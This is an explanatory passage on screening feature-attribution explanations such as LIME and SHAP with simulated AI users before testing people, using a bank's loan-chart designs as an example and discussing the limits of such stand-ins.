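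Nofshin and colleagues generated feature attributions with particular properties instead of comparing methods such as LIME and SHAP. The simulations suggested that correctness would matter for forward simulation and for checking whether a model had used a forbidden feature, such as gender in a loan decision. They also suggested that robustness, which means giving similar inputs similar explanations, would matter for counterfactual simulation. The benefit of keeping explanations short depended on the cognitive budget.

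The researchers made these predictions before they tested real users, and the results matched. This is more convincing than reproducing a known result. But the simulated users best predicted the decisions of the top-performing participants, so they may be a better guide to what an explanation can do for a capable, attentive person than to what it does for most people.

### Screening explanations before testing people

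AI stand-ins are most useful for ruling out explanations. Suppose a bank has forty designs for a chart that explains its loan model. It could train an agent to predict the model's decisions with each design, drop the designs that don't improve the agent's predictions, and test the best three with loan officers. If an agent can't predict better with a chart after training on a thousand decisions, the chart probably contains little that would help an officer predict them. Adding one of the rejected designs to the human test would check whether the screening had worked.

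An AI model can only stand in for human participants if it uses the explanation. A language model that already knows how to do the task may score the same with a good explanation as with a useless one, so a lack of improvement isn't good evidence against the explanation. A trained agent can also fail for technical reasons. When Chen, Johnson and colleagues replaced their usual agent with a simpler kind in the furniture task, the simpler agent got 48% right with LIME after 16 examples and 99.6% after 64.

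A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because an agent may find a pattern in forty numbers that no officer would notice. The bank would still need to test its officers to find out whether they understand the chart, remember it the next day, or become more confident without predicting any better, and how the chart interacts with what they already believe. An officer who is sure that people with steady jobs always repay may misread a chart that gives jobs almost no weight, while an agent trained only on the bank's data has no such belief.
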